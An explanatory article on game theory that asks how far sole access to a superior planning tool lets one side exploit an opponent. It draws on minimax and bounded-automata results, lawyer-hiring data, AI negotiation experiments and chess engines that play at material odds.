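# Exclusive access to a superior planning tool: how far one side can exploit an opponent who lacks it

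## Games, strategies and what a better planner adds

How much can one side in a contest win if it plans far better than its opponent? This is a question in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Chess players, wage negotiators, traders and wartime staffs have all faced versions of it. People now ask it most often about artificial intelligence, because a company or a state might come to have a system that plans better than anyone else can. A children's game is enough to introduce most of the few terms needed to answer it.

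In matching pennies, two players, Anna and Ben, each lay down a coin at the same moment. Anna wins a dollar from Ben if the coins match, and Ben wins a dollar from Anna if they differ. The table gives Anna's result first and Ben's second.

| | Ben: heads | Ben: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Anna: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The numbers are payoffs. A strategy is a full rule for playing, which in this game can be as short as "always heads" and in chess would have to contain a reply to every position. A best response is the strategy with the highest payoff against a given opposing strategy. If Ben always shows heads, Anna's best response is heads, and she wins every round. In a mixed strategy, a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If Ben shows heads six times in ten, Anna still does best with heads every time, and she earns 20 cents a round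 on average. If Ben tosses his coin, she earns nothing on average whatever she does. In the university lecture notes *Game Theory Basics I*, Nachbar (2023) mentions a captain of the American submarine *Lapon* who used dice to randomize the hard turns by which submarines check for a pursuer. The pursuer could have predicted turns that followed a regular pattern.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can randomize among their strategies. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

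Matching pennies is also a zero-sum game, because whatever Anna wins, Ben loses. Every finite two-player game of this kind has a value, the average payoff that each side can hold the other to, and here it is zero. Exploiting an opponent means earning more than the value by playing against that opponent's particular errors, as Anna does when Ben favours heads. Most dealings between people are not zero-sum. If a seller would accept $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $70, any price in between leaves both better off, by $30 in all. Once the sale is certain, though, haggling over the price is zero-sum.

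### What counts as a planner

Game theorists usually assume that each player can effortlessly find a best response, however long the calculation, so a better planner would add nothing. Under that assumption, chess would be about as trivial as noughts and crosses, but for real players the calculation is often the hard part. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) drops the assumption and lets computation reduce a player's payoff. Some standard results then fail, including the guarantee that an equilibrium exists.

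A planner here means a tool that finds better strategies from the same information, resources and legal moves. Benthall and Chuang (2012), in *Computational Asymmetry in Strategic Bayesian Networks*, analysed the effect of such a tool in two invented games. In the simpler one, two players see the same string of random zeros and ones, and each submits a program to guess how many ones it contains. If only one player is correct, that player wins the prize, and if both are correct, they split it. One player's program may run for longer when the string is longer, so it has time to count the ones. The other's must finish within a fixed time, so it cannot read all the digits of a long string. The player who can count does better. Benthall and Chuang call this case trivial, since a program that cannot read its data lacks information as well as computing time.

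The other game removes that flaw. The players face a randomly drawn zero-sum payoff table that treats them alike, and each player's program picks a strategy for it. Player A's program can find an equilibrium strategy for any table. Player B's program can read the whole table but is too weak to find a best response every time. Without knowing anything about B, A can play the equilibrium strategy, which never loses on average and gains on any table where B falls short of a best response. A's average over all tables is therefore above zero. The proof does not establish the size of this edge, which could be tiny, and the edge disappears if B's program can solve the tables too.

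Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, also distinguish thinking from knowing. Both players in their model know everything about the game, and a player's rationality is the length of the repeating sequence of moves the player can carry out.

In practice, good planning tends to come with other advantages, such as better information, that affect games differently. Better information changes what a player knows (a spy tells Anna which coin Ben is about to show), whereas a planner helps its user make better use of what both players already know. A player with better information is never worse off for it in zero-sum games, but *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) notes that it can weaken its holder's position in other games. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a player who moves second and is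 worse off for seeing the opponent's move, because the opponent can then count on an accommodating reply.

A better planner can help its owner gain resources, speed or the power to commit over time, but only through moves the owner could already make. More resources could mean an extra rook, a larger army or more money. Faster action means making the same move sooner. The power to commit is the ability to bind oneself to a course of action and have others believe it, which a good plan does not supply. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) separates good judgement from the power to commit in a model of a firm, where an AI strategist with excellent judgement may still achieve little if the managers doubt its choices and go their own way.

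"First mover" is also ambiguous. It can mean the player who acts first within a game or the party that gets the planner first, and these two kinds of being first can have opposite effects. If Anna gets a planner before Ben does, she may win most rounds of matching pennies, but if she has to lay down her coin first, in full view, she loses every round even with the planner.

Martínez Ordóñez notes in *The Advantage of Moving First Versus a First-Mover Advantage* that acting first never brings this kind of advantage in a zero-sum game, but it can in other games. In her example, a country decides whether to mine part of the sea while a stronger navy decides whether to enter it. If both decide at once, mining never helps the country. If the fleet enters, both sides suffer heavy losses, and if it stays away, the mines only hinder the country's own ships. So the country lays no mines, and the fleet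 enters. If the country can lay its mines before the fleet moves, the fleet stays out. This gain comes from committing first and does not depend on better planning.

### Neither side, one side, both sides

How much a planner helps one side depends on whether the other side has one too. We should therefore compare a side's payoff in three cases: neither side has a planner, only one side has one (sole possession), and both have planners of about equal strength (shared possession).

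Suppose Anna and Ben play a hundred rounds of matching pennies, with $1 going to the winner of each round. Without planners, they each win $50. Now suppose only Anna has a planner, which finds habits in Ben's past choices that he can't see in the same record. If it predicts his next coin nine times in ten, she wins $90 and he wins $10. That accuracy is a generous assumption, because Ben could reduce it to five in ten by tossing his coin. The minimax theorem extends this kind of protection to every finite two-player zero-sum game. If both players have planners, they again win $50 each, before paying for the planners. At $10 per planner, Anna ends up with $80 and Ben with $10 if only she has one, and each ends up with $40 if both do.

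| | Ben has no planner | Ben has a planner |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna has no planner** | 50, 50 | 10, 80 |
| **Anna has a planner** | 80, 10 | 40, 40 |

Anna is better off buying the planner whatever Ben does, because she gets $80 instead of $50 if he has none, and $40 instead of $10 if he has one. The same is true for Ben, so both buy. They still split the money evenly, but each ends up with $40 instead of $50 because together they spent $20 on planners.

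Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither confessed than if both did. The fight over the pot is zero-sum (one player gains what the other loses), but the decision to buy is not, because the players pay a third party for the planners. The dilemma also depends on the price. The planner shifts $40 from one side to the other, so nobody buys at any price above $40, and if planners were free, sharing them would leave both players where they began.

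Economists have measured a table of this form in real disputes, with lawyers in place of the planner. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) examines 814 pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their public safety workers, mainly police, from 1978 to 1995. In each case an arbitrator had to choose the employer's final offer or the union's. Employers won 41% of cases when neither side had a lawyer, 71% when only the employer had one, 19% when only the union had one, and 45% when both did, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 41% with no lawyers. After allowing for how aggressive the offers were, a lawyer raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. The fees, about $5,000 for a union and up to $15,000 for an employer, were small compared with the wages at stake in all but the tiniest police forces.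 Over the years, nearly all employers and unions came to hire lawyers.

Lawyers bring knowledge of the law and of arbitrators as well as planning skill. They also were not assigned at random, and if they turn away weak cases, some of their apparent effect is due to the cases themselves. But when both sides hire lawyers, outcomes clearly return to the starting point, as the theory predicts.

Figures that Ashenfelter and colleagues quote from court-annexed arbitration in Pittsburgh fit the prisoner's dilemma less neatly. Plaintiffs there received 60% of their claim when neither side had a lawyer, 82% when only the plaintiff did, 24% when only the defendant did, and 65% when both did. A plaintiff's lawyer typically takes a third of the award, so a plaintiff who hires one against an unrepresented defendant keeps about 55% of the claim, less than the 60% available without a lawyer. The defendant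 does have a reason to hire first, because a lawyer reduces the award from 60% of the claim to 24%, before fees. The plaintiff then does better to hire one too, keeping about 43% of the claim instead of 24%. Both sides end up worse off than if neither had hired a lawyer, which shows that a tool can spread to both sides even when only one has a reason to adopt it first.

Bargaining between AI systems is a more recent test of the one-sided case. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let AI agents trade its employees' real belongings, and in some runs randomly assigned people a stronger or a weaker model. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, against an average price of about $20. Both sides had a planner, so the figures measure the effect of having a better planner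 rather than the only one. The advantage is far from 90–10, and Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a smaller one in simulated retail bargaining, where buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they did when the agents were equally capable.

Where planning creates value as well as dividing it, the adoption dilemma can vanish. *When AI Joins the Table*, *When AI Joins the Table*

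A 2024 experiment with 120 senior executives gave language models to neither side, one side or both in a negotiation over the sale of a law library. The case had several issues that the parties could trade off against each other. When only one side had help, buyers who had it got deals 48.2% better than their counterparts', and sellers who had it got deals 40.6% better. When both sides had help, joint gains were 84.4% higher than when neither did. Each condition had only 15 negotiations, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the effect of giving both sides help was in the opposite direction from the lawyers' case.

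In a game that is not zero-sum, a player without help can gain when an opponent has it. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each person valued the colours differently. When a player handed the bargaining to an AI delegate, the surplus of unassisted counterparts rose by 21.6%, because the delegate proposed trades that were better for others too.

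These cases leave three questions about any planning advantage. The first is how far above an even split a planner can take its sole holder, when the opponent may have a safe strategy or start with more resources. The second is whether the advantage survives competition, since opponents can adapt, hide their habits or get a planner of their own. The third is whether opponents notice that they need one. They may not, since people in Anthropic's market rated the weaker model's deals as fair as the stronger model's.

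The holder's advantage also depends on how its lead time, the period when it alone has the tool, compares with the resolution time, which is how long the contest takes to reach an irreversible result. Ashenfelter and colleagues observe that if the other party could respond instantly, nobody would gain by hiring a lawyer first. New Jersey's proceedings usually ran for several months, and often for a year or more, so a side that hired early could have its lawyer at work before the other side caught up.

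## What a player without the planner can still guarantee

Ben can protect himself at matching pennies by tossing a coin, because any other odds would give Anna a choice that wins on average. Suppose he shows heads with probability p. If Anna shows heads, she wins a dollar with probability p and loses one with probability 1 − p, so she earns 2p − 1 dollars a round on average. If she shows tails, she earns 1 − 2p. One of these is positive unless p is one half, and then both are zero. This works even if Anna knows he is tossing a coin, as long as she cannot see how it lands.

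A player's guaranteed payoff is the highest average payoff the player can secure whatever the opponent does. If Ben can choose by flipping a coin, his guaranteed payoff is zero. If he has to follow a fixed rule, he can guarantee no better than losing a dollar a round, because an opponent who works out the rule wins every time.

The minimax theorem, which extends this protection to other zero-sum games, is the work of John von Neumann, who proved it in 1928. Write u(x, y) for Anna's average payoff when she plays the mixed strategy x and Ben plays y. The theorem is the equation

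max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)).

The left side is the most Anna can guarantee if Ben learns her probabilities before he chooses his own. The right side is the least Ben can hold her to if she learns his probabilities first. Both equal the value of the game. A player can therefore publish the safe probabilities without losing anything, as long as each random draw stays secret.

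Finding those probabilities can take some work. Suppose that Ben pays Anna $3 when both coins show heads and $1 when both show tails, and that she pays him $2 when they differ. If he tosses a fair coin, she can show heads every time and win 50 cents a round on average. If he shows heads at random with probability 3/8, he wins 12.5 cents a round on average whatever she does. The game favours Ben, but he can lose money at it until he or someone else calculates that probability.

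Chess players don't need to randomize their moves, because nothing in chess is hidden, but what they can guarantee is far harder to calculate. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that finite games in which two opponents take turns and see everything have a solution. One way to see why is to label every finished position as a win, a loss or a draw for White, then work backwards one move at a time. If White is to move and can reach a winning position, the current position is winning too, and so on back to the start. Either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force at least a draw. Nobody knows which, since chess has far too many positions for any computer to label. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) calls a game "weakly solved" only when someone has found a strategy that guarantees its value. Checkers met that standard in 2007.

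A better planner therefore gains when its opponent can't find or carry out the strategy that would guarantee the opponent a better result. In matching pennies, Ben removes this advantage by flipping a coin to choose his move. In chess, the advantage is large enough that a strong player can start a piece down against a weaker one and still win.

### How large a lead it takes

Some strategies are hard to carry out even for a player who knows exactly what they are. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) isolates this difficulty by having simple machines play an endlessly repeated zero-sum game. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. If the moves are heads and tails, a machine that copies the opponent's last move needs two states, and one that repeats a list of 100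 moves needs 100. The players who choose the machines face no such limit on their own reasoning. Each can consider every machine up to the permitted size and pick one at random before play begins, so the opponent does not know which machine it faces.

Ben-Porath showed that if one side's machine has n states, a rival machine with n² or even n¹⁰ states gains no advantage in the limit as n grows. To keep an advantage, the rival needs a number of states that grows exponentially with n.

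In the proof, the weaker side defends itself by drawing n moves at random with the safe probabilities, storing them and playing them in a loop. The rival sees the whole list on the first pass, but it must remember the list to use it on the second, and a machine's only memory is its current state. For any one state in which the rival might start a pass, the chance that it does noticeably better than average against the random list shrinks exponentially with n. The sum of these chances over all the rival's states is still close to zero, unless the number of states is also exponential in n.

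Once they are, the protection fails. Ben-Porath built a machine that starts by playing the best response to the first machine on a list of all the possible ones. If the opponent makes a move that the listed machine would not make, it goes on to the next one. Eventually it reaches the right machine and holds the opponent to what a fixed rule would guarantee. In matching pennies, this means it wins every round from then on.

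For matching pennies this takes n^(2n+2) × 2^n states. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, reduced the number to 2^n times a polynomial in n by noting that a machine working toward winning every round does not need information about how its opponent would behave after a win. Against ten-state opponents, Ben-Porath's formula gives about 10^25 states, while Makarov's construction needs fewer than a billion. Makarov also proved that any such machine needs nearly 2^n states, so the number cannot get much smaller. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, showed that performance improves gradually as size approaches this threshold, and that with about 1.999^n states the larger machine already wins almost every round. They left open how much a machine gains when its size is exponential but well below 2^n.

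A rival can attain an exponential lead in states with little memory, since a machine with 2^100 states needs only 100 bits, enough to store about a dozen letters. Anyone with a notebook can spot that a list of 100 coin tosses is repeating. Ben-Porath's theorem therefore protects a player who reuses old tosses only against a rival with very little memory, while fresh tosses protect against any rival.

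Recycling is safer in a short contest. Neyman and Okada (2000), in *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy*, consider an n-state machine that plays a fixed number of rounds against an opponent with no limits. When the game is much longer than n log n rounds, the machine can secure hardly more than a fixed rule would. Neyman has conjectured that in games much shorter than that, the machine still secures the full value, since the opponent has no time to work out which machine it is facing.

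A player with limited memory can guarantee the value of the game indefinitely if that memory grows fast enough during play. Neyman and Okada's *Growth of strategy sets, entropy, and nonstationary bounded recall* (2009) considers a game in which one player remembers the whole history and the other only the most recent rounds. To guarantee the value, the forgetful player needs to remember a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the time played, which becomes a vanishing fraction of the history. This is enough because even a few rounds can have many possible histories, and the player can prepare a random move for each. In matching pennies, each round has four possible results, so a player who remembers the last ten rounds can use a table of over a million separate coin tosses, one for each possible recent history. The player has to draw that table in advance and keep it secret.

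### Running short of randomness

People are bad at producing random sequences in their heads, so a player with no coin or dice may have too little randomness to play safely. Entropy measures this randomness in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, a toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a move that the opponent can predict with certainty has none.

Neyman and Okada worked out what a player with a limited supply of randomness can guarantee against an unrestricted opponent. Suppose Ben has 0.47 bits for each round. If he uses the nine-in-ten coin throughout, Anna shows heads every time and wins 80 cents a round. He does better by tossing a fair coin in 47 rounds out of 100 and accepting a loss in the other 53, so that he loses 53 cents a round on average. In matching pennies, no scheme beats this rationing. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated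 Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends a result of Budinich and Fortnow to show that a player who lacks a share ε of the randomness that safe play requires loses at least ε dollars a round to the best response. With 60 bits for 100 rounds, Ben loses at least $40.

That calculation assumes an opponent who knows Ben's method and has unlimited computing power. Against an opponent with limited computing power, Ben may be able to make a small supply of random bits last longer by using a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient program can tell from real coin tosses. Such generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they exist, a short seed is enough for a very long game.

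If they do not, an efficient opponent can profit from any player who uses far fewer random bits than there are rounds, as Hubáček and colleagues prove. The opponent first plays safely while observing the player's moves. A learning algorithm then uses those moves to predict the next one the player's seed will produce, and the opponent plays the best response to that prediction. The proof guarantees a gain in only one round, which is tiny when averaged over a long game. How much more an efficient opponent could gain is an open question.

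Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Even if they do, a particular generator may have a flaw that a superior planner might find. A player who relies on a generator runs that risk, but can avoid it by tossing a physical coin out of the opponent's sight instead.

### Games that computing power decides

In other games, randomizing does not help the weaker side, because winning requires solving a problem. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) analyses a game in which a sender names a whole number and a solver wins by finding its prime factors. In ordinary game theory the solver always wins, since every number has prime factors and the theory ignores the effort of finding them. In practice, a sender who picks a large enough number would expect to win.

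In Fortnow and Santhanam's model, each player's payoff shrinks by a constant fraction with every step of computation, so a faster computer has the same effect as greater patience. In their example, both players lose half the prize for every second they take, but one player's computer performs a million operations a second and the other's performs a trillion.

If the sender has the slower machine, it can run roughly a million steps, enough to write down a random number with a little under a million binary digits. The solver can run about a million million steps, or about n² for a number with n digits. The solver is sure to win if some method factors n-digit numbers in fewer than about n² steps. If every method takes clearly longer, there is an equilibrium in which the sender wins, and the sender, who moves first, can steer the game towards it. A computer a million times faster doesn't help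 the solver without a good enough method, and a planner that found one could reverse the result on the same hardware. Cryptographers have long relied on factoring being hard, but they have no proof that it is.

In another example, two players each write down a number, and the larger number wins the pot. Under ordinary theory, this game has no equilibrium because a larger number is always available. If time counts against the players, the game has an equilibrium in which both spend so long writing down huge numbers that the prize becomes worthless to them.

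The factoring result does not hold if the solver's program may contain a ready-made table of the numbers the sender might name, with their factors. Looking up the answer takes hardly any time, so the solver wins even if factoring is hard. The model allows this because only running a program counts against a player, not preparing it. The table would be too large to build for long numbers, but a research team has built a comparable table for one popular form of poker.

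### A safe strategy that anyone can copy

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes and a cap on the number of raises. To play it safely, a player has to bluff at random, with probabilities that must be calculated. Linear programming finds such probabilities quickly for a zero-sum game small enough to write out as a table. But even a toy poker game with six cards has more than 10^86 deterministic strategies. The real game has about 3 × 10^14 decision points, and in the late 1990s the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve poker on that scale.

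Bowling and colleagues announced a solution in 2015. Their program, CFR+, played against itself and kept a running total of regret for each action at each decision point, meaning how much more that action would have earned than the choices the program made. It favoured the actions with the highest totals, and it reset negative totals to zero so that an action that had done badly could be chosen again as soon as it proved useful. Two players who both learn this way approach an equilibrium. A cluster of 200 computers made 1,579 passes through the game in 68.5 days. The work would have taken 900 years on a single processor core.

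The team then calculated the best response to the finished strategy. Exploitability is what a strategy loses to its best response, relative to the value of the game. For this strategy it was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is a compulsory bet that serves as the unit of stakes. A player who folded every hand would lose 750 thousandths. Bowling and colleagues imagine a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years. Because of luck, this opponent would still have at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind.

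A player without the planner can use a copy of a strategy someone else has computed. The player only has to look up each situation and draw a random number to choose an action. No planner, however good, can then win more than about a thousandth of a big blind per hand from that player on average. The strategy does not win as much as possible from poor players, and departing from it to exploit them puts the guarantee at risk.

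Poker is unusually well suited to stored strategies. Its rules are complete and fixed, and everyone agrees on the payoffs, so a strategy computed in 2015 is as good today. Nobody has fully listed the moves in the games that generals and traders face, so a strategy stored for one of them may have been computed for the wrong game.

### How low the guarantee can be

Perfect play guarantees a player at least the value of the game, but that value can be unfavorable. In limit hold'em the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so the other player loses that much on average even without making a mistake. Poker players take turns dealing, which evens out the advantage, but a small country at war with a large one cannot switch positions with it. A chess player who starts without a queen probably cannot guarantee anything better than a loss.

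The minimax guarantee is also only an average. Ben still loses about half his rounds when he tosses a coin. That hardly matters over a hundred rounds at a dollar each, but if he plays a single round for everything he owns, he has an even chance of losing it all.

Outside zero-sum games, the payoff a player can guarantee may be far below what cooperation would bring. Hubáček and colleagues give an example in which two players can each cooperate, show heads, show tails or punish. If both cooperate, each earns 3. If both toss a coin to choose between heads and tails, each earns zero on average. Neither can guarantee more than −3, because the other can always punish, although punishing costs the punisher at least as much. In repeated play, the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation until the last round, since a betrayal gains at most 3 and the punishment that follows costs at least 3.

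The difference is sometimes smaller. *Computer Science and Game Theory* (Halpern, 2008) cites Moshe Tennenholtz's result that, in sealed-bid auctions where the highest bidder pays the amount bid, the equilibrium payoff is at most about 2.7 times what a bidder can guarantee alone.

Guarantees still matter when the players can cooperate, because neither side will accept a lasting arrangement that gives it less than it could secure without the other's help. Neyman and Spencer show how an exponential lead in machine size changes these guarantees in a repeated game. The stronger side can predict its opponent, so the weaker side's guarantee falls to what it could secure with a fixed rule. The stronger side's guarantee rises or stays the same, because the weaker side can no longer punish it unpredictably. Many divisions of the gains remain possible, now including some that are worse for the weaker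 side, though some that are worse for the stronger side may be ruled out.

Limited ability can also help both players. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, players who can plan for every round betray each other in the last one, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. Halpern describes a theorem by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis about automata that play n rounds of this game. If both have at least 2^(n−1) states, betrayal in every round is the only equilibrium. If at least one of them is sufficiently smaller, there is an equilibrium in which both get nearly the full reward for cooperating. Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet showed that in some other games the more limited player even does better than the other.

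## How much planning can outweigh: chess played at material odds

A chess player who starts a rook ahead almost certainly has a forced win, but still has to find the moves. In chess at odds, the stronger player removes one of their own pieces before the game and tries to make up for it by planning better. These games show how often people fail to find the winning moves. If the two sides score equally, the missing piece is worth as much as the difference in planning.

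Chess games between a human and an engine no longer measure anything useful when both sides start with equal material. Such games have been too one-sided to interest spectators for more than twenty years, as Marcogio9 notes in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024). Odds games, in which the engine starts with less material, are still close. They test the value of exclusive access to a planning tool because the human has to play without an engine.

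Most of the evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself. Volunteers have adapted it to give odds, and *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that their bots had played a million games on the chess site Lichess by December 2025. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who wrote the report, runs the bots on his home computers, tunes them and publishes many of their results. He has a stake in the project, but anyone can look up the games.

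### Ratings and computing power

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict a result from the difference between two players' ratings. If Anna's rating is r_A and Ben's is r_B, her expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

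The Bradley-Terry model expresses the same thing more simply. Each player has a strength, γ, and Anna's expected score against Ben is γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B). If she has three times Ben's strength, she can expect three-quarters of the points. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of this strength, so a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how playing strength grows with computing power in Hex, a game in which players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and had them play one another. Among the best networks at each level of training compute, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo points. At that rate, doubling the compute adds 150 points, enough to win about 70% of games, though Jones's rule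 of thumb is two-thirds.

Two-thirds is also the exact answer in a much simpler game, an idea Jones credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Each player draws one random number for every unit of compute, and the highest number wins. Every number has the same chance of being the highest, so a player with compute C1 beats a player with compute C2 with probability

C1 / (C1 + C2).

The model treats planning as a random search for good strategies, in which the side that looks at more of them usually finds the best one. A player with twice the opponent's compute wins 2 games in 3, one with ten times as much wins 10 in 11 (91%), and one with 99 times as much wins 99 in 100. The weaker side can still get lucky, so its chances shrink steadily but never disappear. Jones considers the model's resemblance to Hex suggestive but possibly a coincidence.

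Other games have different exchange rates. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, use a more general formula for the expected score,

1 / (1 + (C2/C1)^α),

where a larger α means that extra compute counts for more. The random-number game has an α of 1. Neumann and Gros calculate about 1.3 from Jones's Hex data. In their own experiments they found 0.55 both for Connect Four and for Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. The table gives the expected scores that follow.

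| Compute relative to the opponent's | Connect Four and Pentago (α = 0.55) | Random numbers (α = 1) | Hex (α = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 59% | 67% | 71% |
| 10 times | 78% | 91% | 95% |
| 99 times | 93% | 99% | 99.7% |

Neumann and Gros could not tell whether the games or the design of the networks caused the difference. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), they report that the pattern does not hold in checkers or in Oware, a mancala game, where networks beyond a certain size became weaker. The larger networks had got better at positions near the end of the game, which came up often but mattered little, and worse at the important early ones.

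All these laws also stop holding near perfect play, since nobody can play better than that. Hex has no draws, so the stronger side can keep winning until play is nearly perfect, but in chess the weaker side can often draw without playing perfectly. An expected score of 75% over a hundred games could mean 75 wins and 25 losses, or 50 wins and 50 draws. Most games between top engines end in draws, as do most correspondence games, in which players may use computers, according to Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026). A better planner may therefore need an opponent's mistake to win from a level start, and it certainly needs one to win from a piece down.

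Elo ratings have another weakness that matters a great deal at odds. They rely on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C even more often. This fails completely in rock-paper-scissors and to a lesser degree in odds chess, where the engine that does best against other engines is not the one that does best against people when starting a piece down.

### Planning for an opponent who makes mistakes

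An ordinary engine looks for the move that does best against the opponent's best reply, which is the principle behind the guaranteed payoff. This works well in a level position but gives no guidance in a lost one, because every move loses to perfect replies.

Suppose an engine that is a rook down can either set a trap or make a quiet move. One opponent in five sees through the trap and wins, and the other four lose. After the quiet move, nine opponents in ten win and the tenth draws. The trap scores 0.8 on average and the quiet move 0.05, even though both lose against a perfect opponent. Real engines work with estimates, so they still prefer some losing moves to others, but their preferences reflect how each move fares against strong replies.

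Before 2023, even the top engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000, the level of a good club player, when giving material odds, as Joshi notes in *Search-contempt* (2025). The developers of the engine Leela first tried a setting called contempt, which makes it play as if its opponent were weaker. In March 2024 Leela still lost 7–3 to the grandmaster David Navara in fast games that it started without a knight, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. Its play also got worse quickly as the handicap grew. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) describes a network that played without bishops as if it still had them, and neglected the resulting weaknesses in its pawns.

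The developers then trained networks specifically for odds. One network always plays a piece down against another that imitates strong human players, so it learns how to play from behind and which replies a person is likely to choose. Kaufman estimates that training an odds network takes between 100,000 and 500,000 games, and that it would take millions if the developers did not start from a network that already played well.

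In 18 unofficial games at knight odds, the new network won 14, drew two and lost two against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, who had 15 minutes a game plus ten seconds a move. Marcogio9 compares this with the best earlier result at that speed, in which the engine Komodo Dragon won three games, drew eight and lost ten over three matches with grandmasters. Some of this improvement must have come from familiarity with boards with a piece missing, since earlier networks were trained on few of them.

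Joshi's experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of assuming a fallible opponent, because it compares two ways of searching. An engine like Leela builds a tree of possible continuations and keeps returning to the most promising branches. The ordinary method does this for both sides, so the longer the search runs, the more weight it gives to the opponent's best reply. Joshi's method stops doing this for the opponent after a fixed number of visits and freezes each reply's share of them. If a mistaken reply has received 30% of the visits by then, the search keeps treating it as 30% likely, however bad it turns out to be. The engine continues to refine its own moves throughout the search.

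Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, the engine played worse when it examined 25 times as many positions. It found the refutations of its own traps and stopped setting them, although the opponent would often have missed those refutations. The developers had therefore limited the search to about 800 positions a move at queen odds and 20,000 at knight odds. Freezing the replies removed the problem in Joshi's test and gained the bots about 150 Elo points against people online. Later versions mix the two methods to avoid blunders, and a long enough search can still make them abandon their traps.

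Extra planning power can be wasted, or even hurt the planner, if the planner has the wrong idea of its opponent. The odds networks reflect only the mistakes that strong players in general tend to make. Training one on a particular person's games might give it a larger advantage against that person.

Part of the technique would work against any opponent. The side that is behind should avoid even exchanges, because trailing nine units to eight is better than trailing five to four. Kaufman uses this point in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) to argue against the view that the bots only play tricks on people. He expects them to be better than ordinary engines at giving odds even against a traditional engine, though by a smaller margin. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler puts more weight on tension. He notes that a side giving odds often has to sacrifice a couple of pawns as well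 to create winning chances.

In *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025) represented each position as a network, linking each piece to the pieces and squares it attacks, defends or controls. Their measure of tension was a standard one for how densely a network is connected (the largest eigenvalue of its adjacency matrix). Tension peaked higher in 1,200 games between grandmasters than in 1,200 games between engines, but the grandmasters exchanged pieces and simplified sooner, while the engines kept positions complicated for longer. These games were not played at material odds, but they suggest why keeping the board crowded is hard on a human opponent.

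### How large a handicap people can lose with

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports the most careful test at a slow speed, held on 29 November 2025, when players gathered at a chess club in Jerusalem to face the bots online. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and could earn prize money for a win or a draw. The engine moved at blitz speed, playing up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card. In 31 of the 38 games, it started without a rook, against 17 players rated from about 1900 to 2463.

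The engine won 18 of the rook-odds games, drew eight and lost five. It scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%, which corresponds to a lead of 155 Elo points. Its opponents' ratings averaged 2166, so its performance rating was 2321. A person who keeps a rating of 2300 over 30 games qualifies for the title of FIDE master, two steps below grandmaster.

Against titled players the performance rating was even higher, at 2417 over 17 games. This is normal for the bots, because their settings are based on an opponent strong enough to score half the points at the given odds. The engine therefore allows an early draw by repetition if the opening goes badly. Weaker players tend to take the draw, while stronger ones play on and often lose.

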